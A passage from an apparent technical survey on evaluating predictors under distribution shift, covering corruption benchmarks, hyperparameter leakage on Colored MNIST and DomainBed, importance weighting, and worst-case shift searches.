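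Dividing by a reference does not remove the implicit weighting either. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping if training on one also makes a network robust to the other. ImageNet-C contains three kinds of noise and four of blur, which overlap a good deal, so its average counts robustness to them several times. Laugros and colleagues put these seven and pixelation in one group, and the remaining seven corruptions in another.

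| ResNet-50 version | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |

ANT and AugMix are training methods meant to make networks robust. ANT has the better average over all 15 corruptions, about 64 against 66 for AugMix, where lower is better. AugMix would have the better average if the first group's weight were below one third instead of 8/15. The average also doesn't cover corruptions outside the benchmark. When Laugros and colleagues covered the edges of the images or a random square with a uniform colour, ANT and two of the three other robust networks did worse than the standard network.

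### Failure points

The scores described so far first combine errors within each environment. Dünkel and colleagues instead track each image as the scale of a generated snow or style shift increases. An image's failure point is the smallest scale at which the classifier gets it wrong, and the distribution of failure points shows how many images first fail at each scale. Under snow, failures accumulated gradually, while under the cartoon style most occurred around a scale of 1.5.

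Finding each image's failure point requires a version of the same image at every shift value, so it does not work with fresh samples in each environment. Images that the classifier gets wrong before any shift need separate treatment because the shift did not cause those errors. Images classified correctly throughout the sweep have no failure point, so a mean failure point would leave out the most robust cases. The median can still be computed if at least half of the images fail.

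Recording only the first failure also leaves out later recovery. Suppose three classifiers are tested on the same images at three scales. Classifier A misclassifies a new 30% of the images at each scale and classifies the previous ones correctly again. Classifier B misclassifies the same 30% at every scale. Classifier C also misclassifies a new 30% each time, but continues to misclassify the previous ones.

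| Classifier | Error at scales 1, 2, 3 | Share that has failed by scales 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30%, 60%, 90% |
| B | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30%, 30%, 30% |
| C | 30%, 60%, 90% | 30%, 60%, 90% |

A and B have the same error curve, and A and C have the same failure points, so neither summary can replace the other. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes labels that would separate the cases by classifying both losses and corrections as transient or persistent as severity rises.

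Changes in opposite directions can also cancel within a single environment. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of household robots, pairs each shifted run with an unshifted one. If 15 of 100 runs change from success to failure and 12 change from failure to success, the success rate drops by 3 points although 27 outcomes changed. Some outcomes might change without any shift if the policy or simulator is random, so repeating the unshifted runs would help estimate how many do.

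### One number or the whole curve

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed benchmark partly to prevent researchers from cherry-picking or changing the criteria for success, and choosing the score in advance helps prevent both. Testing forty classifiers on ImageNet-C produces 3,000 error rates, and almost any author could find a flattering comparison among them.

Choosing between training methods also requires a way to rank them, and the usual one is return in training. Zhao and colleagues used the area under the curve to test whether training return identifies robust policies. Across seven variants of PPO, training return and area under the curve were negatively correlated in 18 of 20 combinations of task and shift. With only seven points per correlation, just three of the 20 would be significant on their own at the 5% level, but the general direction is a reason not to select on training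 return alone.

A single number is perhaps hardest to avoid in regulation, because a pass mark has to be set on one. Eastwood and colleagues note that the same quantile is known in finance as "value at risk", and that its uses include banking regulation. They suggest that in medicine, people could specify which quantile matters.

The best argument for publishing whole curves comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) plot the share of items for which some alteration of size at most ε causes an error. This curve is the cumulative distribution of failure points. It never falls as ε grows, because a larger ε also permits every smaller alteration.

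One study examined 22 recent conference papers and found that 12 reported results for a single threshold ε. It also compared four methods for training robust networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The adversarially trained network had the lowest error of the four at ε = 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). The study also proves that, for any two disjoint sets of thresholds, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier has the lower error throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. A ranking based on a fixed list of thresholds may therefore not hold at other thresholds, although knowing that the curves have a particular shape, such as a parabola, rules out most of these reversals.

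Dünkel and colleagues likewise urge researchers to report accuracy at each scale instead of a single metric. They still summarise their own comparison with a relative corruption error, which suggests that the practical question is what to report alongside the score.

One recent approach is to report the mean, the score in the worst environment and the dispersion together. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for detectors of generated images and video, while also showing the results for individual environments. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), a study of fake-news detectors, shows why the mean alone is not enough. Two detectors averaged 91.58% and 91.63% accuracy but scored 86.96% and 89.66% in their worst subject areas. A third averaged 88.65%, with 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science.

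Even these three numbers don't show where a predictor fails. Between θ = 0 and θ = 2, the pooled predictor's risk is highest at 0. A predictor with the mirror-image curve, highest at 2, would have the same mean, worst case and standard deviation, but it would be the better choice for a site whose gauge has stopped responding. Reporting the value of θ where the worst case occurs distinguishes the two.

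## Keeping the test environments unseen

A sweep measures performance under unseen shifts only if the test environments had no influence on the predictor. One check is to ask whether the experimenter would have ended up with the same predictor if those environments had been different. Testing on new samples isn't enough. If someone tunes a network on images from Colored MNIST's reversed-colour environment, testing it on new images from that environment doesn't measure performance under an unseen shift.

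Information about the test environments can leak in four ways:

- The training data include test data, sometimes by accident. The usual version of Rotated MNIST makes every environment by turning the same 1,000 digits, so a network trained at some angles has already met every digit in the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, treated this as leakage and gave each angle its own digits.
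- The experimenter chooses settings, or the moment to stop training, by performance in the held-out environments.
- Researchers design a method around a benchmark whose test environments they already know.
- A network's pre-training data already contain the shift.

Reusing the same test items along the grid is harmless, as long as none of them appear in training.

### The settings behind IRM's first results

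Arjovsky and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST at p = 0.1 and 0.2 and tested at p = 0.9. Their accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Training method | Source environments | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

According to Kamath and colleagues, the team picked ERM's settings arbitrarily. For IRM, the team tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the two sources and the test environment. *Fishr* (2021) puts the number of trials at 50.

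The main problem is that the selection criterion leaks the fact that colour will be misleading. Accuracy is linear in p, so a network can do well at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 only if it largely ignores colour. Chance matters less, since picking the best of 50 equally good settings on 10,000 images would inflate an accuracy near 67% by only about one point.

*Fishr* and *DivIL* (2025) later copied these settings exactly, including a penalty weight of 91257.18613115903. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) also used IRM's default settings, to avoid tuning on test data, but the defaults already reflected such tuning.

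These methods depend heavily on the choice of settings. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) includes variants of Colored MNIST in which the sources also differ in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. The team tried 340 random settings at each level of difference. When the sources differed strongly, V-REx beat guessing in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three variants, and IRM never did.

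The REx paper also found that the penalty has to increase at the right moment in training, and it suggests finding that moment from source data alone by waiting until the network starts to memorise its training images. But this idea came from observing training runs on Colored MNIST, so success there would be weak evidence for it. The paper says the idea needs testing on a different task.

### DomainBed's three selection rules

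Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software package for comparing training methods under equal conditions. For each method and held-out environment, they tried 20 random settings and chose among them by three rules:

1. Source validation sets aside a fifth of the data from each source and picks the network with the highest accuracy on the combined set.
2. Leave-one-source-out trains one network per source, each time without that source, and tests it on the missing one. It picks the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all the sources.
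3. Test-environment validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on separate data from the test environment. It allows one look per setting and no early stopping.

They do not consider the third rule a valid way to benchmark methods, and included it to show what better selection might achieve. The July 2020 version of their paper reports these accuracies on Colored MNIST:

| Selection rule | Method | 0.1 held out | 0.2 held out | 0.9 held out |
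|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| Source validation | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-source-out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| Leave-one-source-out | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% |
| Test-environment validation | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% |
| Test-environment validation | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% |

A row may look like an error curve, but each column comes from different networks, trained on the other two environments.

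When the p = 0.9 environment is held out, the validation images come from the p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 environments. A predictor that uses only colour is right on 85% of these images, while one that uses only shape is right on at most 75%. Source validation therefore rejects any network that ignores colour, even if IRM has produced one. The networks it selects are right about 10% of the time at p = 0.9, like the colour-only predictor.

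When 0.1 is held out, the sources are 0.2 and 0.9, and colour agrees with the label in only 45% of the pooled images. When 0.2 is held out, colour agrees with the label in 50%. In both cases, shape is the better cue in the pooled data, so even ERM comes close to the 75% ceiling.

Another problem with leave-one-source-out is that it favours settings that prevent learning. Suppose 0.1 is held out. A network trained only at 0.2 learns to follow colour and is right 10% of the time at 0.9. One trained only at 0.9 learns the reversed rule and is right 20% of the time at 0.2. Their average is 15%, whereas a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. This probably explains the accuracies between 46% and 50%.

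When both methods are tuned on the test environment, IRM beats ERM by 35 points at 0.9. The original gap was 50 points, but only IRM had been tuned that way. In DomainBed, such tuning raised ERM's accuracy from 10% to 30%. The two studies used different networks and ranges of settings, so the gaps are not strictly comparable. IRM still seems to make networks that ignore colour easier to obtain, but someone with only the source data would have no reason to choose such a network. In the random-settings runs of Kamath and colleagues, selection on source data would also have picked a network with a higher test loss than always predicting 0.

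Across DomainBed's seven datasets, IRM's average accuracy rises from 66.0% with source validation to 69.2% with test-environment validation. Colored MNIST alone accounts for 2.6 of those 3.2 points.

Specialised methods sometimes keep their advantage when models are selected on source data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* used source validation throughout. Its best specialised method beat ERM by 78.2% to 69.9% at diagnosing motor faults, but by less than one point at classifying sentiment.

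### Stating a shift budget

Choosing a predictor arguably requires some information about the test shift. Suppose two sites have the same data from gauges with slopes θ = 1 and θ = 2. One site will use its predictor at θ = 2 and the other at θ = −2. The pooled predictor is better for the first site and X₁ is better for the second, but a selection rule that uses only the source data must choose the same predictor for both. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing settings always requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

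An experimenter can state such an assumption as a shift budget, a limit on how far the environments may move from the sources. On Colored MNIST, the budget might be that colour disagrees with the label at most half the time. Extrapolating from the two source accuracies to that limit, p = 0.5, as described earlier for p = 0.9, gives 50% for the colour-only predictor and 75% for the shape-only predictor. With 5,000 validation images from each source, each estimate has a standard error of about three points, small enough to tell the predictors apart.

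This rule would choose shape without using any test images. Tuning IRM supplied similar information, but readers of the results could not see it. Stating the budget is more honest because readers can dispute it or ask for results under another one. An experimenter who knows that the benchmark reverses the colours can still set the budget to suit. The calculation also relies on accuracy being linear in p, which would not hold for noise or rotation.

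Researchers who tune on test environments can limit the damage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest restricting the number of times accuracy is checked on those environments, as they did themselves, or adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it.

Requiring one choice of settings to serve several test environments also reduces the gain from selecting on test data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much average accuracy rose when they selected settings on test data instead of source data. On one group of environments from DomainNet, a large image collection, the gain fell from 0.82 points with separate settings for each test environment to 0.53 points with shared settings for three. On one group from NICO++, which varies the backgrounds of photographs, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points. A sweep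 should use one choice of settings for the whole grid.

Researchers should also report exactly what they could see, so that readers can judge the risk. Gupta and Sethi write that their software recorded accuracy in the test environments during training, but that their selection rule did not use it. They also disclose that they chose the margin for calling two methods equivalent after seeing their first results, but before the added runs had finished.

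### Development values and locked values

A sweep has many test environments, so the experimenter can use some for development and hold back the others until the predictors are final. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), for example, tested networks on Colored MNIST from p = 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. An experimenter who trained at p = 0.1 and 0.2 could use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for development and hold back 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

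That split would protect very little. Any two development values determine a network's whole accuracy line, so tuning on them amounts to tuning on the locked values. Likewise, in the running example, one development value and the two sources determine a linear predictor's parabola. Fresh samples at the locked values still guard against settings that scored well by luck, but they add no information about the shift.

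The problem also arises, in a milder form, when a curve has no known formula. If an image classifier's accuracy changes smoothly with noise, a developer can estimate its accuracy at 0.40 fairly well from its accuracies at 0.32 and 0.48. Locking every other level therefore gives little protection. Locking the whole upper end is better, because accuracy can collapse there with little sign of it at lower levels.

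The best protection is a second shift axis that nobody uses during development. Someone who tunes on colour could reserve a test with blurred digits. In the running example, the reserved axis could be noise added to both inputs, which harms the X₁ predictor more than the pooled predictor. Tuning on the slope would not reveal this. A poor result on the second axis would show how narrow a claim about the first is, without refuting it.

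The REx paper uses one image dataset for development and another for testing. The team chose settings by test performance on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, and applied them unchanged to PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They did not tune on PACS because each of its environments is a source in some runs and the test in another, so looking at any of the results compromises the rest. REx led ERM by 1.7 points on VLCS and by 0.5 on PACS. Leakage from tuning on VLCS test results may not explain the whole drop, because the datasets differ in other ways. The test is also demanding because settings that suit one kind of shift may be poor for another.

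Even a locked axis provides an unseen test only once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls benchmarks of this kind "contradictory" because evaluating a model in a new environment already uses that environment. After publication, other researchers can tune on the locked axis too. With synthetic sweeps, researchers can usually build a replacement axis with little effort.

### Networks with unknown pre-training

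Locking away the test environments does not remove what a network learned before the experiment began. To study this, Yu and colleagues took a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and compared training only its last layer on the source data with training the whole network. If success in the test environments depended mainly on the source data, training the whole network should work better.

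On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, training only the last layer was better on average than training the whole network, at 67.9% against 65.5%. On the sketches in PACS, it was far worse, at 45.9% against 77.1%. In most cases, training only the last layer did relatively better when the test pictures were more like ImageNet. This suggests that some of the apparent generalisation came from pre-training, but it isn't conclusive, because training the whole network on a small dataset can also damage useful features that didn't come from the test environment.

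Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or pre-training without labels. With one label-free method, training the whole network was again better on Office-Home, at 57.3% against 43.4%. But pre-training without labels still exposes the network to the images. The best result was also about ten points lower than with labels, so comparisons of methods made this way may not apply to the stronger networks people would use.

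The 2026 multimodal benchmark shows how hard it is to call an environment unseen. One of its datasets contains actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. When humans are held out, the training clips show only animals and cartoons, but the video network was pretrained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of human action videos. With video and sound, ERM scored lower than a model trained on the test environment by 17 points for humans, 20 for animals and 35 for cartoons. Earlier exposure to real footage could explain the smaller gaps for humans and animals, although cartoons may simply be harder to generalize to from the other two.

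Experimenters can report the complete system's accuracy at each shift value even when they don't know whether it was previously exposed to the test environments. ERM's 76% accuracy on human actions holds for that network regardless of earlier exposure, but it does not show that the network learned to recognise human actions by training on animals and cartoons.

Comparisons between training methods can also remain valid if every method starts from the same pre-trained weights, as in Gupta and Sethi's six conditions, but the conclusion then applies only to those weights. A method might score higher because it preserves more of what the model learned in pre-training, rather than because it learns more from the sources. Repeating the comparison from differently pre-trained weights would help separate these explanations.

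The experimenter can make a stronger claim by creating the spurious relation after pre-training has ended. For Colored MNIST, a coin toss could decide which colour goes with which label. The network may have learned to recognise digits and colours in pre-training, but it cannot have learned the outcome of the toss, so any reliance on that pairing must come from the source data. This does not work for blur or noise, because the network may have learned to handle such distorted images in pre-training.

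## Reweighting existing data and searching for the worst shift

Adding a second shift axis adds few environments if the experimenter varies one parameter at a time, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical as parameters are added. With 11 values per parameter, two parameters give 121 environments and five give 161,051. At 100 samples per environment, the five-parameter grid requires about 16 million samples.

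Varying one of five parameters at a time takes only 51 environments, but it misses damage that comes from combinations. In the running example, let σ² be the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y. The pooled predictor 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂ then has the risk

0.16 + σ²·[0.08 + 0.32(θ − 2)²].

At θ = 2 and σ² = 1, this is 0.24. Raising σ² to 4 adds 0.24, and lowering θ to 0 adds 1.28. Doing both adds 5.36, more than three times the sum of the separate increases.

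One compromise is to change at most two of the five parameters at once, which takes 1,051 environments and shows every pairwise effect. Another is to test 1,000 random combinations, which gives a good estimate of the average risk but has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one combination out of a thousand. All these designs need data from new environments. When nobody can collect such data, the experimenter has to reuse existing data.

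### Importance weighting

Suppose the data come from a distribution P and we want a predictor's risk under another distribution Q. Importance weighting uses the identity

risk under Q = average under P of w × loss, where w = q/p.

Here p and q are the probabilities, or densities, of a case under P and Q. Cases more common under Q get weights above 1, and the others get weights below 1.

In a sample of 10,000 Colored MNIST images from the source with p = 0.1, colour disagrees with the label in about 1,000 images. We can imitate another value of p by weighting each of these images by p/0.1 and each of the others by (1 − p)/0.9. If the loss is about equally noisy in both groups, the effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), is roughly the number of equally weighted images that would give the same precision.

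| Target p | Weight if colour disagrees | Weight if colour agrees | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.89 | 9,000 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.78 | 6,923 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.56 | 3,600 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.33 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 | 1,233 |

At p = 0.9, the 1,000 disagreeing images determine nearly the whole result, but they are still enough to estimate the accuracy of a perfect shape-only predictor with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Extrapolating from its overall accuracy in two sources, as described earlier, would give a standard error of 4.6 points even with twice as many images, because that method does not account for which images have the misleading colour.

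Reweighting fails if the source contains no disagreeing images, because it cannot add cases that P never produces. Every image then has the same weight, and a predictor that uses only colour appears to be 100% accurate at p = 0.9, where its true accuracy is 10%. The effective sample size does not reveal the problem, since equal weights make it 10,000.

Moving several parameters together makes the weights more uneven because the weights for each parameter multiply. If five independent yes-or-no features each rise in frequency from 10% to 50%, the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 60.

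Reweighting can work even worse with continuous variables. In the running example, reweighting data from slope θ = 1 to imitate θ = 1.4 reduces the effective sample size to 60% of the actual sample size. At θ = 1.5 the weights have infinite variance, so the estimated risk has no finite standard error at any sample size.

### Bounding the shift and approximating the loss

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) replaces the grid with a search for the most damaging shift within a size limit. The method needs only data from the original distribution and the predictor's loss on each case. It has five steps.

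1. Choose which conditional distributions may change. One choice is the probability that a doctor orders a laboratory test, given the patient's age and disease status. Everything else stays fixed, including how the test results depend on the disease.
2. Add a shift function s(Z; δ) to the natural parameter of each chosen distribution, where Z stands for the variables it depends on. For a yes-or-no variable, the natural parameter is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The function can add the same δ for everyone, or δ₀ for healthy patients and δ₁ for sick ones. It has to be zero when δ is zero.
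3. Bound δ, for example by requiring the vector's length to be at most λ. The permitted distributions form a "parametric robustness set".
4. Approximate the loss to second order around no shift: loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ. The vector g and the matrix H are covariances between the loss and the shifting variables, so the experimenter can estimate them without any weights.
5. Find the δ within the bound that makes this approximation largest. Standard algorithms do this quickly even with many parameters.

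Measuring shifts in log-odds helps make them comparable across variables. Adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.6 may be realistic, but adding it to a probability of 0.0001 makes a rare event about a thousand times as common. A log-odds shift large enough to raise 0.6 to 0.7 would raise 0.0001 to only 0.00016.

Each changing distribution must have a natural parameter, so it must belong to an exponential family. Exponential families include the normal and Poisson distributions and every distribution of a yes-or-no variable, so the requirement restricts only continuous variables and counts.

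For the running example, the approximation is exact because the risk is a parabola in θ. From data at θ = 1 alone, the method gives a risk of 0.56 − 0.64δ + 0.32δ² for the pooled predictor. At δ = −3, or θ = −2, this is 5.36, which is correct. Reweighting could not have got even halfway to θ = 2. But the calculation assumes that only the gauge's slope changes, and data from θ = 1 cannot confirm that. The approximation is also exact for mean shifts in linear models, the setting of anchor regression.

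In other cases, the second-order approximation is accurate only for small shifts. For example, the colour-only predictor on Colored MNIST has an error rate equal to p. Starting from p = 0.1, the approximation for a shift of δ in the log-odds of p is 0.1 + 0.09δ + 0.036δ². At δ = 1 this gives 22.6%, close to the true 23.2%. At δ = 4.39, where p reaches 0.9, it gives an impossible error rate of 119%.

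### Which testing policies are plausible?

Thams and colleagues illustrate the choice of bounds with a simulated hospital. Half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The predictor uses the test result, if there is one, and whether a doctor ordered the test, since an order is itself evidence of disease. It diagnoses 75% of patients correctly.

If the testing probabilities can change without limit, the worst case is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Accuracy then falls to 16%, but no hospital would adopt such a policy. The team next limited how much the log-odds of testing could change for sick patients relative to healthy ones. In the new worst case, doctors test nobody and accuracy is 50%. Finally, the team required the change to be the same for all patients and allowed the overall testing rate to fall from 50% to no lower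 than 30%. Worst-case accuracy is then 69%.

The predictor is the same throughout, so a worst-case accuracy means little without the bound that produced it. The team suggests showing domain experts both the worst shift and its effect on accuracy, then tightening the bound if the shift is unrealistic. It would be safer to ask the experts about the shift before they see the accuracy, because otherwise someone who wants the model approved can keep calling damaging shifts unrealistic until the result looks acceptable.

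### A search over 31 parameters

The team also tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. An image generator produced the faces from yes-or-no attributes such as age group, baldness, glasses and lipstick. The shift used 31 parameters to change how often these attributes occurred and how they depended on each other and on gender. A grid with only two values per parameter would contain about 2.1 billion environments.

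The team ran each search on 100 separate sets of 1,000 images. With δ limited to a length of 2, the second-order method found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A direct search, which maximised the reweighted loss, lowered it only to 88.9%. The second-order method found the more damaging shift in 96% of the sets and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for the direct search.

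One typical shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%, and made many smaller changes. None of 400 random shifts of the same length reduced the predictor's performance as much. Even a fairly large random sample of environments would therefore have made the predictor look more robust than it was.

The generator could also produce new images under each shift, so the team could compare the estimated accuracies with the true ones.

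| Limit on length of δ | Second-order search: true accuracy | Its own estimate | Direct search: true accuracy | Its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The direct search greatly overestimates the damage from the shifts it finds. It probably picks shifts that give very large weights to a few misclassified images, much as the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The second-order estimate is good for small shifts but 18 points too low at a limit of 10. At limits of 8 and 10, the direct search finds more damaging shifts than the second-order method does, but its estimates for them are too inaccurate to use.

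The most reliable combination was to find the shift with the second-order method and then estimate its effect by reweighting. On average, the estimate came within about 2 points of the true accuracy at every limit. Reweighting works much better when it isn't also used to choose the shift. If a simulator is available, drawing new data at the chosen shift is even better.

The search covers only changes in recorded attributes. It would not reveal that the classifier fails in poor lighting if nobody had recorded the lighting. It would also miss failures that occur when images with the same recorded attributes begin to look different.

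### Worst-case subpopulations

Specifying a shift function takes some knowledge of how the data might change. The method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) requires less from the user, who specifies only which variables may change, which must keep their distribution, and a share of the population. Using only those two sets of variables to select it, the method then finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss.

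This too is a form of reweighting. With a share of 10%, the selected cases get a weight of 10 and the rest get 0, so 10,000 patients leave an effective sample of 1,000. Small shares therefore need large datasets. The method also has to estimate the expected loss for each kind of patient, and if the model used for this averages a rare, high-loss group together with other patients, the method will underestimate the worst-case loss.

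The team applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They let test ordering change but kept the distribution of demographics and disease fixed. The hospital that supplied the data ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of emergency patients. A second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%, the same rate as in the worst-case subpopulation with a 39% share. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was about the same as the estimate for that subpopulation.

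This is encouraging because the estimate used no data from the second hospital. However, this is only one hospital, and the team needed its testing rate to know which share to look at. A close match is also partly luck, since a real hospital need not be as bad as the worst case. The more useful finding may be that accuracy fell where doctors tested patients widely instead of selectively, because it identifies the kind of hospital to worry about.

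Without such outside information, the share is hard to choose, because a user who asks for the worst 20% of patients may not realise how extreme that is. Thams and colleagues show that in their simulated hospital, any share below 27% leads to the absurd policy of testing all the healthy patients and none of the sick. Doctors there test 27% of healthy patients and leave 27% of sick patients untested, so a smaller subpopulation can consist entirely of these two groups.

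Neither method can create cases that the data lack. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department data, which cannot be used to measure how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

### The smallest damaging shift

All the methods so far require the user to choose how large a shift to consider. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) instead starts from the highest acceptable loss, which the user sets, and finds the smallest shift that pushes the loss above it. In a sweep, this is the point where the error curve crosses that limit. For the pooled predictor in the running example and a limit of 1, it is the lower of the two crossings found earlier, at θ ≈ 0.46.

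This method has no shift parameter, so Namkoong and colleagues measure the size of a shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(q/p) under the shifted distribution Q. It is zero if Q matches the original distribution P and infinite if Q contains cases that P never produces. The smallest damaging shift weights each case in proportion to exp(k × loss), with k just large enough for the average loss to reach the limit.

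Suppose two models both have an error rate of 10%. One errs on 10% of patients in every age group. The other errs on half of the patients over 80, who make up 20% of the population, and never on anyone else. If only the age mix can change, the first model's error rate stays at 10%. The second model's rate doubles when the share of patients over 80 rises to 40%, a shift with a divergence of 0.10. But if any change is allowed, the two models look equally fragile, because the search can give more weight to each model's mistakes. The measure is informative only when the user restricts what can shift.

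The team did this with a US health survey. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether low-income people had recently visited a doctor, and allowed shifts only in core variables such as employment and health status. They set the error rate limit at 44%.

| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Smallest damaging shift |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
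| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, had the lowest error rate but failed under a smaller shift than the other two models. In later survey years, up to 2018, its accuracy fell substantially while theirs stayed stable. It had relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed over time. The scores correctly identified the least robust model but did not reliably measure how much the models differed. The random forest scored close to LightGBM and far from logistic regression, but in later years it performed about as well as logistic regression.

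The method's main attraction is that an acceptable loss is easier to discuss than an acceptable KL divergence. Users still have to judge which shifts are plausible, because a score of 0.64 ranks a model against others but gives little indication of whether such a shift will happen. The score is also hard to estimate when the acceptable loss is set very high, because it then depends on rare, very large losses.

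Other versions define damage or shifts differently. Gupta and Rothenhäusler measure the smallest shift that changes the sign of an estimated effect, according to a 2024 survey by Yu and colleagues. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) replaces the KL divergence with a measure based on optimal transport, which allows shifts to alter the cases themselves as well as their weights. The method therefore covers corrupted data that the original distribution never produced.

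### Estimating risk in one known population

Sometimes the new population is already known, and only its outcomes are missing. A hospital may have records of its own patients before it adopts a model, but not yet know how well the model predicts their outcomes. The evaluation data can also lack some outcomes, because doctors learn them only for the patients they test.

Ulichney and Coston (2026) address both problems together in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. The simplest solution multiplies two weights, one for how common a patient type is in the new hospital and one for how rarely such patients are tested in the old one. To reduce the noise this multiplication creates, their estimator first predicts the model's loss for each patient in the new hospital and averages the predictions. It then corrects that average using the weighted errors of the predictions on patients with known outcomes.

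They used parameter sweeps to test the estimator, which is a method of evaluation, rather than a predictor. Three of the sweeps varied the average of the new population's inputs, the spread of those inputs, and how strongly testing depended on the inputs, with ten values per sweep and 200 repetitions per value. Methods that corrected only one of the two problems were biased. Multiplying the weights gave nearly unbiased estimates, but they were noisier than the new method's.

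Further sweeps violated the method's assumptions one at a time. All the estimators became increasingly biased when a hidden variable affected both testing and outcomes, and when the relation between inputs and outcomes differed in the new population. Data from before adoption cannot rule out either problem. The new estimator stayed nearly unbiased when the team removed all outcomes from one tail of the old population. Simple weighting did too, which suggests that the new population had few cases in that tail.

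The pair also used real patient records from several hospitals, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true risk. Their estimator had the least bias in the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones, but its total error was not always clearly smaller. At one of these hospitals, a method that corrected only for the difference in patients did about as well.

### Choosing between a grid and a search

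With one or two shift parameters, a grid is usually the better choice because it shows where each predictor has the lowest risk. In the earlier example with slope θ and variance σ², if θ ranges from 0 to 2 and σ² from 1 to 4, a perfect search would find a worst-case risk of 5.60 for the pooled predictor and 4 for X₁. It would not show that the pooled predictor has the lower risk in about four-fifths of that region, but a small grid would.

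With five or more parameters, a full grid is rarely practical, and a search can find combinations that nobody would have thought to test. But failing to find a damaging shift is weak evidence that none exists, because the search may have used a poor approximation or left out the variable that matters. A search also returns only one bad point, so it can miss other, unrelated ways the predictor fails.

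The two approaches work well together. After finding a damaging δ, the experimenter can test 11 environments along the line from no shift to that δ, using new data if possible. The curve shows whether the loss rises steadily or only near the end. Another 121 environments can cover the two parameters that contribute most. To compare predictors, the experimenter should also test each one on the shifts that the search found for the others, because results on a shift chosen to hurt one predictor are weak evidence of how it ranks against the others under different shifts.

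## What a sweep shows about shift in deployment

Neither a grid nor a search shows whether the shifts it tests will occur where people use the predictor. Anyone who takes a good sweep result as evidence of good performance in use relies on five premises about deployment shift, the difference between the source environments and the conditions of use:

1. The conditions of use differ from the sources along the axis that the sweep varied.
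2. The difference lies within the tested range.
3. Whatever the sweep held fixed also stays fixed in use.
4. The artificial shift affects the predictor in the same way as the real one.
5. The score gives each environment roughly the weight it will have in use.

### Which changes do the damage in tabular data

Many sweeps change only the inputs, for example by adding blur or altering the mix of ages. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined how often such changes explain real accuracy losses on tabular data, such as census records. Its benchmark, WhyShift, moves predictors between US states, cities or years.

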